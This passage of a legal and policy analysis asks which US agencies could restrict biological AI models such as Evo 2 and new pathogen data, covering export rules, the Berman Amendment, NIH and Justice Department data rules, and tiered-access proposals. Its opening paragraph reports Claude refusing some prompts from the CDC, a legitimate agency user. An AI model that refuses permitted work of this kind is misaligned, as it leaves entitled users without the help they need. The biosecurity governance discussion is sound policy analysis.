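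The two courts also viewed an AI model's refusals differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Lin found no sign of malice or even carelessness, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. One reason the D.C. Circuit gave for thinking Claude unreliable was that restrictions had kept it from doing what government users asked. A developer that blocks dangerous biological requests could face the same complaint from a health agency that has good reason to make such requests.

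### A hosted biological model and an open one

Suppose Commerce sends a letter like the one Anthropic received to a company hosting a biological model that predicts how well variants of listed viruses spread. The government would have a stronger case in two respects. First, it could name the controlled item, because the export list includes technology for producing particular viruses, though it is doubtful that a predicted score counts as such technology. Second, it could rely on section 744.4 of the EAR instead of the military-intelligence rule. That section lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use an item to make biological weapons anywhere in the world.

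Commerce could also use its emerging-technology power, as it did in 2021 when it added an entry for software for machines that assemble DNA. BIS first published that control as a proposal and asked for comments. A similar entry for biological models would avoid the doubt about whether anyone had properly identified Fable's technology.

Remote access would still be a problem, because a virologist in Toronto who queries the hosted model receives a prediction but no copy of the model, and the Remote Access Security Act is not law. Commerce would therefore do best to control specified answers about listed viruses, or bulk querying that could copy the model. Such a rule would leave most research unrestricted, but it would look more content-based than the June order did, since officials would decide by subject which answers need a licence. A ban on all foreign use is easier to describe as neutral,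 but it burdens far more speech and relies on a weaker reading of the export rules.

A biological model would probably have fewer customers than Fable, many of them universities and drug companies, so its developer might be able to check their nationalities and keep serving Americans. Foreign researchers would lose more. The Next Web reported that the June order cut off the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute while it was testing the two models. An order on a virus model could also cut off a foreign laboratory working on a vaccine.

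Commerce would have much less power over open weights. Once a developer posts a model's weights publicly, the exclusion for published information removes them from the EAR, and the two rules that allow "is informed" letters, on military intelligence and on biological weapons, apply only to items subject to the EAR. Commerce would therefore have to send its letter before the developer posted the weights. A judge might then view the letter as an order against publication, which the developer could challenge as a prior restraint if weights count as speech.

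Orders like the one in June may also make open models more attractive. Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the United States has shown it can withdraw a hosted model from its allies without warning, and they list open-weight models among the ways other countries can protect themselves. A foreign laboratory that depends on a hosted virus model has the same reason to download an open one, if a good enough one exists.

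## Evo 2: which agency could restrict an open biological model

Evo 2 is an AI model of DNA whose weights anyone may download. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, built it with Stanford University, the chip company Nvidia and other partners. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training the model on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every main branch of life. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word in a text. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, including in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also write new sequences as long as the genome of a simple bacterium.

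The Evo 2 team released the model's weights, code and training data under an open-source licence in February 2025. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, in March 2026. No federal statute expressly lets an agency restrict such a release, so an agency that wanted to restrict Evo 2 would have to rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

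### What the developers left out

Before training Evo 2, its developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to prevent an open model from spreading the ability to design dangerous human viruses.

The exclusion worked as intended in the developers' tests. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses. Its scores for altered proteins from human viruses did not correlate at all with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked, although its scores for bacterial and human proteins did. When testers tried to make it generate proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

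EvolutionaryScale similarly left viral proteins out of the training data for its protein model, ESM3. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that this noticeably reduced the model's performance on virus tasks. Later training can restore some of the ability that such exclusions remove, as Brixi and colleagues acknowledged when they released Evo 2.

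This is early evidence from two models, and Evo 2's own developers ran the tests that found it weak on viruses. Two of the researchers who cite those tests to support data controls also worked on Evo 2. One of them, Pannu, has asked Congress for narrow rules on biological models.

### Evo 2 as speech

Evo 2's developers would have a better First Amendment claim than most companies that post weights. The Third Circuit asks how people use a file, and some people use this one to learn about biology. Brixi and colleagues found patterns inside the trained model that match known parts of a genome, such as the boundaries between coding and noncoding stretches of a gene. They also released a web tool that lets other researchers explore those patterns. But most people who download the weights probably only want to run predictions, which a court could treat as using a tool.

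The code and the training data have stronger claims to First Amendment protection than the weights, because scientists can read both. A skilled user with a model's code, training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model, according to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. A judge would therefore ask how much an order restricting only the weights would improve safety.

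A restriction on Evo 2 would also be hard to draft narrowly. A rule limited to models trained on human viruses would not cover Evo 2, because its developers left those viruses out of the training data. A rule broad enough to cover it would restrict a model that helps researchers interpret cancer mutations and that failed its developers' tests on human viruses. The government's best reply is that someone could add the missing virus data, but this is a stronger reason to control the data than to control Evo 2.

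### Exports, pathogens and medical devices

The Commerce Department's current rules under the Export Control Reform Act do not cover Evo 2's weights, because the Arc Institute published them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security could remove biological model weights from the exclusion for published material, as it did with computer files for making guns, but that would do little about copies already abroad.

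The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department regulate dangerous pathogens inside the country. They keep the lists of "select agents" under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. A laboratory must register before possessing, using or transferring a listed agent, and anyone who works with one must first pass a government security check. The rules also cover some genetic material, such as DNA or RNA from which someone could produce an infectious form of a listed virus.

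These are all physical things. A text file with the same sequence is not a select agent, and a model trained on millions of such files is even further from being one. If someone used a model's output to make a listed virus, the law would cover the virus but not the model. Congress did consider information when it wrote the 2002 Act. It barred the agencies from releasing certain registration and security records to the public, but put no similar limit on what laboratories publish about their research.

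Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944 also gives the CDC a broader power to make rules that officials judge necessary to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or crossing state lines. The CDC used this power to ban many evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic, but the Supreme Court ended the ban in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021). The Court thought the section's examples, such as fumigating buildings and destroying infected animals, illustrated measures that act directly on the disease, and it found the link between evictions and infection too remote. The link between posting Evo 2's weights and an outbreak is even more remote, because someone would have to design a pathogen, make it and release it.

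The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. If a company sold Evo 2's BRCA1 predictions to hospitals for diagnosing patients, the FDA could probably require the company to show that they were reliable. Posting the weights for researchers would not give the FDA the same authority, because nobody is offering a diagnosis. FDA review would also miss the danger of someone misusing the software for something else, since it covers only whether a device is safe and effective for its medical purpose.

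### Grants, laboratories and supercomputers

NIH makes research grants under the Public Health Service Act, and it could require grantees to share certain models only with vetted users. That requirement would face the same First Amendment limits as a grant condition on data.

A White House policy on synthetic DNA, issued on November 5, 2026, shows both the strength and the limits of funding rules. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters and verify their customers. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But the policy does not cover companies, individuals or laboratories that take no federal research money, and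 a matching policy for model weights would not cover them either.

The Energy Department owns national laboratories and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. It decides who can use them and on what terms, so it could require a scientist who trains a model there to keep the weights private. It can also withhold models that its own laboratories build. Its power over other people's information comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which covers only nuclear subjects. The department could not use any of these powers to restrict a biological model that a group trained elsewhere with its own money.

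### The Berman Amendment

The President could declare an emergency and invoke IEEPA, but that statute is difficult to use against an American developer. He would also have to overcome its exception for informational materials, known as the Berman Amendment.

Representative Howard Berman proposed the amendment after the government seized books and magazines from embargoed countries, and Congress passed it in 1988. It bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information and informational materials. The Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, read the amendment narrowly, so in 1994 Congress extended it to materials "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include publications, films, artworks, CD-ROMs and news feeds, but the list is not exhaustive.

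Evo 2's training data almost certainly qualify for the exemption, since they are DNA sequences that anyone can read. The weights are less certain to qualify, because the government would call them a tool and could cite *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011). Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer, had marketed software and a database on chemical production to Iranian customers. The Third Circuit upheld his conviction, accepting Treasury's rule that the exemption protects only works already complete. It deferred to Treasury as *Chevron* then required, but courts in other circuits no longer owe Treasury that deference.

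Treasury's rule would help the Arc Institute if model weights count as informational materials. Evo 2's weights would then meet Treasury's condition because, unlike a hosted model's future answers, they were already finished when the institute posted them.

The Berman Amendment does not protect espionage, or exports "otherwise controlled" under older export law for national security or to stop the spread of weapons. The government would argue that the weapons exception covers a model useful for making biological weapons. But the export rules do not currently control published weights, so Commerce would first have to write a control. The President would then have little need for IEEPA.

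### The Defense Production Act and the 10^23 threshold

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry for national defense. He can make companies fill government orders first and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act's definition of "materials" includes some technical information, so a government lawyer might argue that the President could allocate model weights to approved users only. But he can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to defense. Weights are not scarce, because every download creates another copy.

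The Act also lets the President demand information from industry, and President Biden used that power in his October 2023 order on AI. The order directed Commerce to require companies to report on the powerful models they were training, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

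Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate whether it crossed that line. The data come in tokens, which for Evo 2 are single letters of DNA. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. That gives a common rule of thumb:

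training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the largest version of Evo 2, with 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24

Brixi and colleagues give the same estimate, which leaves out some technical details of the training. The rule covers some of the three versions of Evo 2 but not others.

| Version | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^23 |
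|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 40B | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | About 22 times the threshold |
| Evo 2 7B | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 | About 6% below it |
| Evo 2 1B | 1.1 billion | 1 trillion | 6.6 × 10^21 | About 7% of it |

The middle version is close enough for rounding to matter. Its name suggests 7 billion parameters, and with that figure the estimate rises to 1.01 × 10^23, just over the line. The largest version of ESM3 was clearly above the threshold, since Brixi and colleagues list it at 1.07 × 10^24 operations. (The rule of thumb gives less than half of that from the parameters and tokens they list, which is still more than four times the threshold.)

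Evo 2 40B supports CDT's objection to thresholds based on computing power, since it far exceeded this one even though its developers had left the most worrying viruses out of its training data. Officials could still have used the reports to decide which models to examine more closely, and developers don't have to guess whether a rule applies to them when it depends on a number they can easily calculate.

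President Trump revoked the 2023 order a month before Evo 2's release, but the order would not have stopped the release even if it had still been in force. It required reports but gave nobody the power to block a release. It also referred to "companies", and the Arc Institute could have argued that a nonprofit was not one.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 expressly empowers the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that does not comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Evo 2 40B used less than a quarter of that, though the Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities are comparable. A more serious obstacle is that a general-purpose model must, by definition, competently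 perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion, so a model that generates DNA probably does not qualify. The Act also exempts models that developers make solely for scientific research. The Commission could therefore use its express powers against a dangerous chatbot, but it probably has no more power over Evo 2 than American agencies have.

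### NTI's voluntary framework

Developers can restrict their own models without a statute. Carter and Butchello propose that developers match access to a model's risk, rated from level 1 (very low) to level 4 (high). The scheme is based on case studies, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop. The rating depends on how someone could misuse the model, and on factors such as whether it was trained on new laboratory data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

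| Risk level | Who should get the full model | Who should get hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 | The same users, if they have a reason to use the model | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 | The same users, if they have a specific project that needs the model | The same users, if they have a reason to use the model |

The checks get stricter at each level. For level 2, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a suitable institution or group. For level 3, it might check a passport or hold a video call, and look at the user's publications. For level 4, it also reviews project plans and might ask for proof of funding. Hosted access has looser requirements because the developer can watch for unusual requests and keep its safeguards in place.

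Evo 2 closely resembles the paper's example of a level 2 model, which has learned from large amounts of varied genetic data and works across many forms of life, but whose output nobody has tested in a laboratory. If Evo 2 is level 2, the Arc Institute should have offered hosted access to everyone and given the weights only to users it had checked. The institute could answer that its own tests on human viruses justify level 1. The framework does not settle the point because developers have no established way to assign risk levels, as Carter and Butchello acknowledge.

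Some companies already limit access to their models in similar ways, for both commercial and safety reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins, but gives the weights only to noncommercial users. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through a hosted service and has openly released only a smaller version, for academic research.

University scientists have less reason to follow the framework. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, argues that those committees reward open code and open weights and would give little credit for a restricted release. Hosting a model also costs money for as long as people use it, and Carter and Butchello want funders to help pay. They warn that checks on legitimacy tend to favor rich, established institutions,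 and recommend flexible criteria for researchers elsewhere.

Because the framework is voluntary, a developer who adopts it has no First Amendment claim. Licence agreements could give the framework legal force, and Carter and Butchello would use them to stop recipients from passing on higher-risk models. A developer could sue someone who broke such an agreement, but the lawsuit would not recover copies already passed on.

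Adopting the framework could also bring a developer back under the export rules, as vetted access would for the virus table. Even under the framework, most foreign users would not have needed a licence for Evo 2, because its weights do not clearly match any entry on the control list. But Commerce could have imposed a licence requirement by letter, as it did on Anthropic, whereas it cannot do so now.

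### What the bills of 2026 would change

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January. Within 90 days of enactment, the bill would require the director of the White House science office to list every federal authority over biosecurity and biosafety, state which agency holds each one and whether the agency uses it effectively, and identify gaps and overlaps. The director would then have up to 90 more days to tell Congress what new authorities the government needs, if any.

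*Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) welcomed the bill because the United States "still lacks clear, accountable oversight for biological risks". The search for an agency with power over Evo 2 supports that complaint. But the bill would let the director carry out the plan that follows the review only through administrative action that existing law allows. If the review found that no agency can restrict open biological weights, Congress would have to pass another law to give one that power.

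The bill's immediate new power is over synthetic DNA. Commerce would have a year to write rules requiring companies that sell DNA, or machines that make it, to screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. Unlike the November funding policy, these rules would apply regardless of the customer. They would raise far fewer First Amendment problems than a limit on model weights, because selling a physical molecule is ordinary commerce. Someone could still download Evo 2 and generate any sequence, but might be unable to order the DNA.

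S. 3741 would not restrict model weights or the publication of data. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, research and build prototype models that predict what a DNA sequence does, to help identify dangerous DNA orders. A good model of that kind could also be misused, so the government would have to decide how widely to share its own.

A House bill from July would authorize officials to shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Its sponsors were responding to a cyber incident, not a biological one. A shutdown order could close the Arc Institute's website for Evo 2, but it would not affect the copies people have already downloaded.

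Other proposals would protect biological data from thieves or make the data easier to use. The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* describes two pairs of bills announced in September. One pair, H.R. 10568 and S. 5522, would direct the federal cybersecurity agency to help secure systems that hold genetic data. This help would keep intruders out but would not stop the data's owner from publishing it.

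OpenAI supports three bills that would make more biological data available for AI research, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported. One would have NIST write standards to make federally funded biological data usable for AI. Another, the Web of Biological Data Act, would have the Energy Department set up a central system to make such data easier to obtain. The department could probably set conditions on who used its system, though only for the data it held. A third would create a NIST programme on biological measurement and on guidance for developing biotechnology safely. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which none of these bills would do.

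Congress had not enacted S. 3741 by mid-November. The tracking site wtfvote.us lists its latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. NTI wants the bill's sponsors to combine it with H.R. 10197, a House bill on DNA screening, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Any of these bills that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. More than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, but Democratic leaders have not yet agreed on what kind of AI legislation to pursue.

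## Human genetic data: NIH access rules and the Justice Department's bulk data rule

No agency has clear power over an open model like Evo 2, but the government has restricted access to human genetic data for years. NIH decides which scientists may use the genetic data in its repositories, mainly to protect the people who took part in the research. The Justice Department limits the sale and transfer of Americans' genetic data to China and five other countries, mainly to keep it from their intelligence services. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who wants controls on some new pathogen data, told Fordham Now, his university's news site, that those controls could be modeled on privacy law.

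### From application to use agreement

DNA can identify a person even after names are removed from genetic data. By 2014, when NIH issued its Genomic Data Sharing Policy, researchers had identified participants in supposedly anonymous collections, according to The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules*. NIH therefore lets anyone download the less sensitive data, but scientists usually need approval to see data about individuals.

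A scientist who wants controlled data describes her project in an application, which an official at her university also signs. A data access committee, made up of NIH employees, checks whether the project fits what the participants agreed to. If the participants consented only to cancer research, for example, the committee should refuse a study of intelligence. If the committee approves the project, the scientist and her university accept a use agreement, in which they promise to keep the data secure, to use it only for the approved project, and not to try to identify anyone or pass the data on. Approval normally lasts a year, after which she must renew it or close the project.

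NIH (2025) set common standards in September 2025 for repositories that it supports and that rely on federal employees to approve access requests. It phased the standards in by February 2026.

NIH has power over the data partly because it runs or pays for the repositories and partly because its grant terms require scientists to deposit their data. In 2016 Congress expressly allowed NIH to require grantees to share data. It also let the health department refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for research data that could identify a participant. Officials had no similar authority to refuse requests for the details of the H5N1 papers. A later spending law directed NIH to take account of national security in its genetic data policies.

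In December 2025, NIH proposed a stricter policy for the research it funds (NIH, 2025). Universities would have to control access to 11 types of human data, including genetic data, even if they kept the data on their own computers. They could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the university judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement required or allowed open sharing. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, asked NIH to clarify what universities would have to do (Randolph, 2026). The comment period closed in March 2026.

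NIH cannot justify the proposal by its custody of the data when a university holds the data, so it would have to rely on the grant. Its position would still be stronger than in the Stanford heart case, because the policy would restrict records about individual people and leave scientists free to publish their findings.

The proposal excludes research that produces only non-human data, so it would not cover the invented virus table. NIH also wants to remove non-human genetic data from the 2014 policy, which would leave that data under a general data-sharing policy.

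### Slow and unexplained decisions

Scientists have complained about the committees. Bloomfield and colleagues write that committees can take months to decide, that some decisions seem arbitrary or obscure, and that some seem intended to block lines of research that officials dislike. Scientists who disagree with a refusal find it difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a 2019 article on access to public cancer data, which is a narrow basis for judging how common these problems are.

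Such faults seldom give a scientist a First Amendment claim when the government is only deciding who may use its own data. The exception is when the government refuses access because of viewpoint, which it may not do even with its own property. A scientist who gets no reasons for a refusal will struggle to prove this.

The lack of deadlines and clear standards would matter much more in a rule for private data. If Congress made a private laboratory ask an NIH-style committee for permission before sharing the virus table, the laboratory could object on those grounds, as Bernstein did over encryption code.

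### The 2025 bar on users in six countries

On April 2, 2025, NIH announced that institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela would lose access to its controlled data two days later. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) includes Hong Kong and Macau in the ban. The ban affected 21 databases, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred from NIH* (2025). These held data on subjects such as cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was also ending projects already under way (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*).

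Whether the notice applies depends on where an institution is, so it covers an American working at a Beijing institute but not a Chinese citizen working at a university in Ohio.

NIH described its access ban as consistent with the Justice Department's rule, which took effect the same week. But that rule exempts the government's own databases, so it did not require NIH to exclude anyone. NIH could act in two days, without a hearing or public comment, because it controlled the data, but it did not control the copies that private companies held.

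### What the Justice Department restricts

The Justice Department's rule covers those private copies. President Biden ordered it in February 2024 under IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, and it has been in force since April 8, 2025, as Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) gives its text and the reasons for it. President Trump kept the rule, and eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* shows that it was still in the regulations in July 2026.

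The Justice Department's rule applies to dealings with the same six countries and with "covered persons". These include companies based in one of the countries, companies at least half owned by such companies or by the countries, and foreigners who mainly live in one of the countries. A Chinese citizen who is in the United States counts as an American for this purpose, unless the Attorney General has named him individually. The deemed-export rule, by contrast, treats a conversation with him in Boston as an export to China.

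The rule applies only to large amounts of data. It counts everything that the same two parties exchange over 12 months:

| Type of data about Americans | What it records | Rule applies above |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic | DNA sequences and genetic test results | 100 people |
| Epigenomic | Chemical changes that affect which genes are active, without altering the DNA sequence | 1,000 people |
| Proteomic | The proteins in a cell, tissue or body | 1,000 people |
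| Transcriptomic | The RNA copies that cells make from their genes | 1,000 people |

Results from a single-gene test count as genomic data, so a company reaches the limit with 101 customers. Some commenters thought the limit should be higher for these results than for whole genomes, because they reveal less about who someone is. The Justice Department refused, partly because it was worried about uses that don't depend on identifying anyone, including the development of biological weapons. The rule still applies if the company removes names or encrypts the files.

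For most personal data, the rule bans sales to covered persons but lets them work as employees or suppliers if the American company follows specified security measures. For bulk data in the four categories above, it bans those arrangements too. An American company that sells such data to a buyer in France must contractually bar the buyer from reselling it to a covered person.

The rule can also restrict AI models. In one of its examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company in a listed country. If the company knows or should know that a user could extract the records from the chatbot, selling the parent a subscription is illegal. A model that learned general patterns from the records but could not reproduce them would probably fall outside this example.

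The Justice Department's rule exempts most academic science. It does not apply to work under a federal grant or contract, which leaves agencies such as NIH to set their own conditions. It also exempts data needed for drug approvals, many clinical trials, and influenza sharing under the World Health Organization's framework. Research with a Chinese partner is unaffected if nobody pays or gives anything else of value for the data. The rule also does not cover data that anyone can get from an open repository.

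### Virus data in human samples

Sequencing a swab from a patient's nose may produce sequences from both the patient and a virus. Under the rule, human data "excludes pathogen-specific data embedded in human ‘omic data sets". A company could therefore separate the virus sequences and sell them to a Chinese laboratory. The patient's sequences would still count towards the limit of 100 people, and records of who was infected could count as health data, which has a limit of 10,000 people.

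The Justice Department excluded pathogen data from the rule after a commenter argued that such data serves distinct public-health purposes. The exclusion is a little odd, because the department was worried that foreign governments might use human genetic data to make biological weapons. But it makes more sense in a rule about personal data, and it lets laboratories share virus sequences during an outbreak without first checking who owns a foreign partner.

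The rule would not cover the virus table even without the exclusion, because the table contains no information about any person and the definition of sensitive personal data leaves out data that does not relate to an individual.

### Is technical data "informational material"?

The Justice Department issued the rule under IEEPA, so the rule is subject to the Berman Amendment's exception for informational materials. The department defined these materials as "limited to expressive material" and excluded data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". The word "otherwise" implies that technical data is never expressive. On that reading, the exception does not cover a plain table of DNA sequences and might not cover Evo 2's training data, although a more ordinary reading of "information" would include the training data.

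The department argues that the examples Congress listed, such as films, all carry ideas. It adds that *Loper Bright* does not weaken its position, because IEEPA expressly lets the President issue "regulations prescribing definitions", and courts still respect powers Congress has delegated. It claims that its definition is the best reading of the statute in any case.

The argument from delegation is weaker than it looks, because IEEPA allows definitions necessary to exercise the powers it grants, and the Berman Amendment limits those powers. If the executive could define "informational materials" however it liked, it could remove a limit Congress placed on it. The argument from the statute's examples is better, but those examples include CD-ROMs, which can hold a table of measurements as easily as an encyclopedia.

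The definition also fits badly with the protection *Sorrell* gave pharmacy records. The department replies that the First Amendment and the Berman Amendment need not cover exactly the same things. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it doesn't resolve the constitutional question.

The Justice Department lists "the posting or publication of health-related research data online by individual researchers" among the expressive activities that the rule exempts. The same table could therefore be non-expressive when a company sells it to a Chinese buyer and expressive when a scientist posts it. If a government lawyer quoted the definition to stop a laboratory from publishing the virus table, the laboratory could quote the exemption in response.

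### Why few people have challenged the rules

Part of the explanation is that most American scientists have little reason to sue. A small 2024 study for the government found that few American researchers worked with partners in the six countries, and that none of the existing collaborations it examined involved data sharing that the rule would cover. It found only one active clinical trial of the relevant kind with a site in China. Foreign institutions abroad have no First Amendment rights to assert.

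The law also favors the government, but for reasons that apply unevenly to a private laboratory with a virus table.

NIH's strongest argument is that it is lending out information it holds. In *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting* (1999), a publisher wanted to sell lawyers and other businesses the addresses of people the police had arrested. California released the addresses for purposes such as journalism and scholarship, but not for selling products. The Supreme Court rejected the publisher's broad challenge to the law, noting that California could have refused to release any addresses. It added that the state was not "prohibiting a speaker from conveying information that the speaker already possesses".

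In *Sorrell*, private pharmacies held the information, and Vermont lost. A laboratory that measured the virus variants with its own money is in the same position as those pharmacies, so the government cannot cite custody of the data as a reason to stop it from publishing.

NIH could still stop distributing dangerous virus data itself, because it runs GenBank, an open database of genetic sequences from all kinds of organisms. It could move some new virus entries into controlled access without restricting what anyone else publishes. This would have only a modest effect unless other countries cooperated, because GenBank exchanges its data daily with partner databases in Europe and Japan.

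Privacy concerns strengthen both agencies' legal case. The Justice Department compares its rule to laws on selling credit reports, phone records and video rental lists, which courts have upheld. In *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), for example, a federal appeals court let the government stop a credit bureau from selling marketing lists made from consumers' files. The court gave the lists less First Amendment protection because they concerned purely private matters. *Sorrell*, decided ten years later, makes such rulings less secure, but the Supreme Court suggested in that case that a consistent medical privacy law would be easier to defend than Vermont's.

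A virus has no privacy interest, and how well it spreads is clearly a matter of public concern. People who give DNA to a study set conditions on its use, but no research participant has set conditions on the use of the table's measurements. The government would have to rely on public safety instead. That interest may well be more compelling than privacy, but the government could not use the precedents on private information to support it.

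The foreign-affairs argument is the one that best extends to pathogen data, though only for some transactions. If the laboratory wanted to sell the virus table to a company in China, the President could probably use IEEPA to forbid the sale through a rule like the Justice Department's. He would need to declare an emergency that covered pathogen data, since the present one concerns Americans' personal data. Judges would probably defer to the government's assessment of what China might do with the table.

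Courts might not defer on everything. In *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988), a case about American documentaries sent overseas, the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that speech gets less protection when its audience is abroad. If the laboratory posts the table for everyone, most of the deference disappears, because an order against posting would also keep the table from American readers.

If the rule copied the Justice Department's exemption for open data, publication would also defeat it. The laboratory could put the table in an open repository, and the Chinese company could download it for free. The exemption weakens the controls on human data less, because a company that posted its customers' genomes would risk violating privacy laws, break its promises to customers and anger them. The virus table contains no personal data, so no one would have a privacy objection to its publication.

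## Biosecurity Data Levels: a proposal to restrict new pathogen data

In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), a five-tier scale from BDL-0 to BDL-4 that matches access controls to the risk of pathogen data. They want to keep owners from publicly posting the most dangerous new data. Export law stops applying to a table of virus measurements, for example, once its owner makes it public. The proposal appeared as a short article in *Science* and a longer technical paper. It had not moved beyond a proposal by that September, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

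Bloomfield told Fordham Now that biological AI models would be hard to regulate directly because many groups can build them and doing so is becoming cheap. His co-author Jassi Pannu added in *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that academic biologists depend on sharing models and adapting one another's work. She thinks functional data are a better target because producing them takes money, a laboratory and expertise. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), she said that legitimate researchers should have the data but nobody should post them for anonymous download.

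More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. Axios reported this as support for the Biosecurity Data Levels framework itself, but according to the technical paper, the researchers endorsed controls in general before the levels were designed.

### Five levels of access

A dataset's level depends on what an AI system could learn from it.

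| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who would get access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is most of biology | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Registered users |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new species or escape detection | Users who have proved their identity |
| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular use |
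| BDL-4 | How altered viruses could spread, cause disease or evade immunity better than natural ones | Users who pass a screening in advance |

Each level adds technical controls to those of the level below. At BDL-1, the host keeps logs and limits how much a user can download. BDL-2 adds physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace a leaked file. At BDL-3, the data go into a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where scientists run their own code on the data and take away only results that the host has checked. OpenSAFELY already does this with health records in England. BDL-3 also requires the host to plant decoy records and monitor how users type. BDL-4 adds facial recognition.

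Some of these tools are not ready. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that hidden marks may not survive editing and that it may be impossible to keep sensitive data masked throughout a research project.

The controls would also restrict some models. A scientist who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take its weights out of the secure system. Pannu explained in the podcast that controlling the data would achieve little if the scientist could publish the model.

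Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that perhaps dozens of laboratories, or fewer, produce data at the top two levels. She said she had no figures for this and that little is known about private laboratories. The guess about laboratories also leaves out BDL-1, which is much broader. Read literally, BDL-1 includes every new genetic sequence from a virus that infects plants, animals or people, so it would affect many scientists who never measure how dangerous a virus is.

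### Old data and outbreaks

The rules would apply only to newly created data, so nobody would have to take down existing files. This makes the proposal easier to carry out and much easier to defend than one that required removing them, but it also leaves a good deal of virus data available to anyone who wants to train a model.

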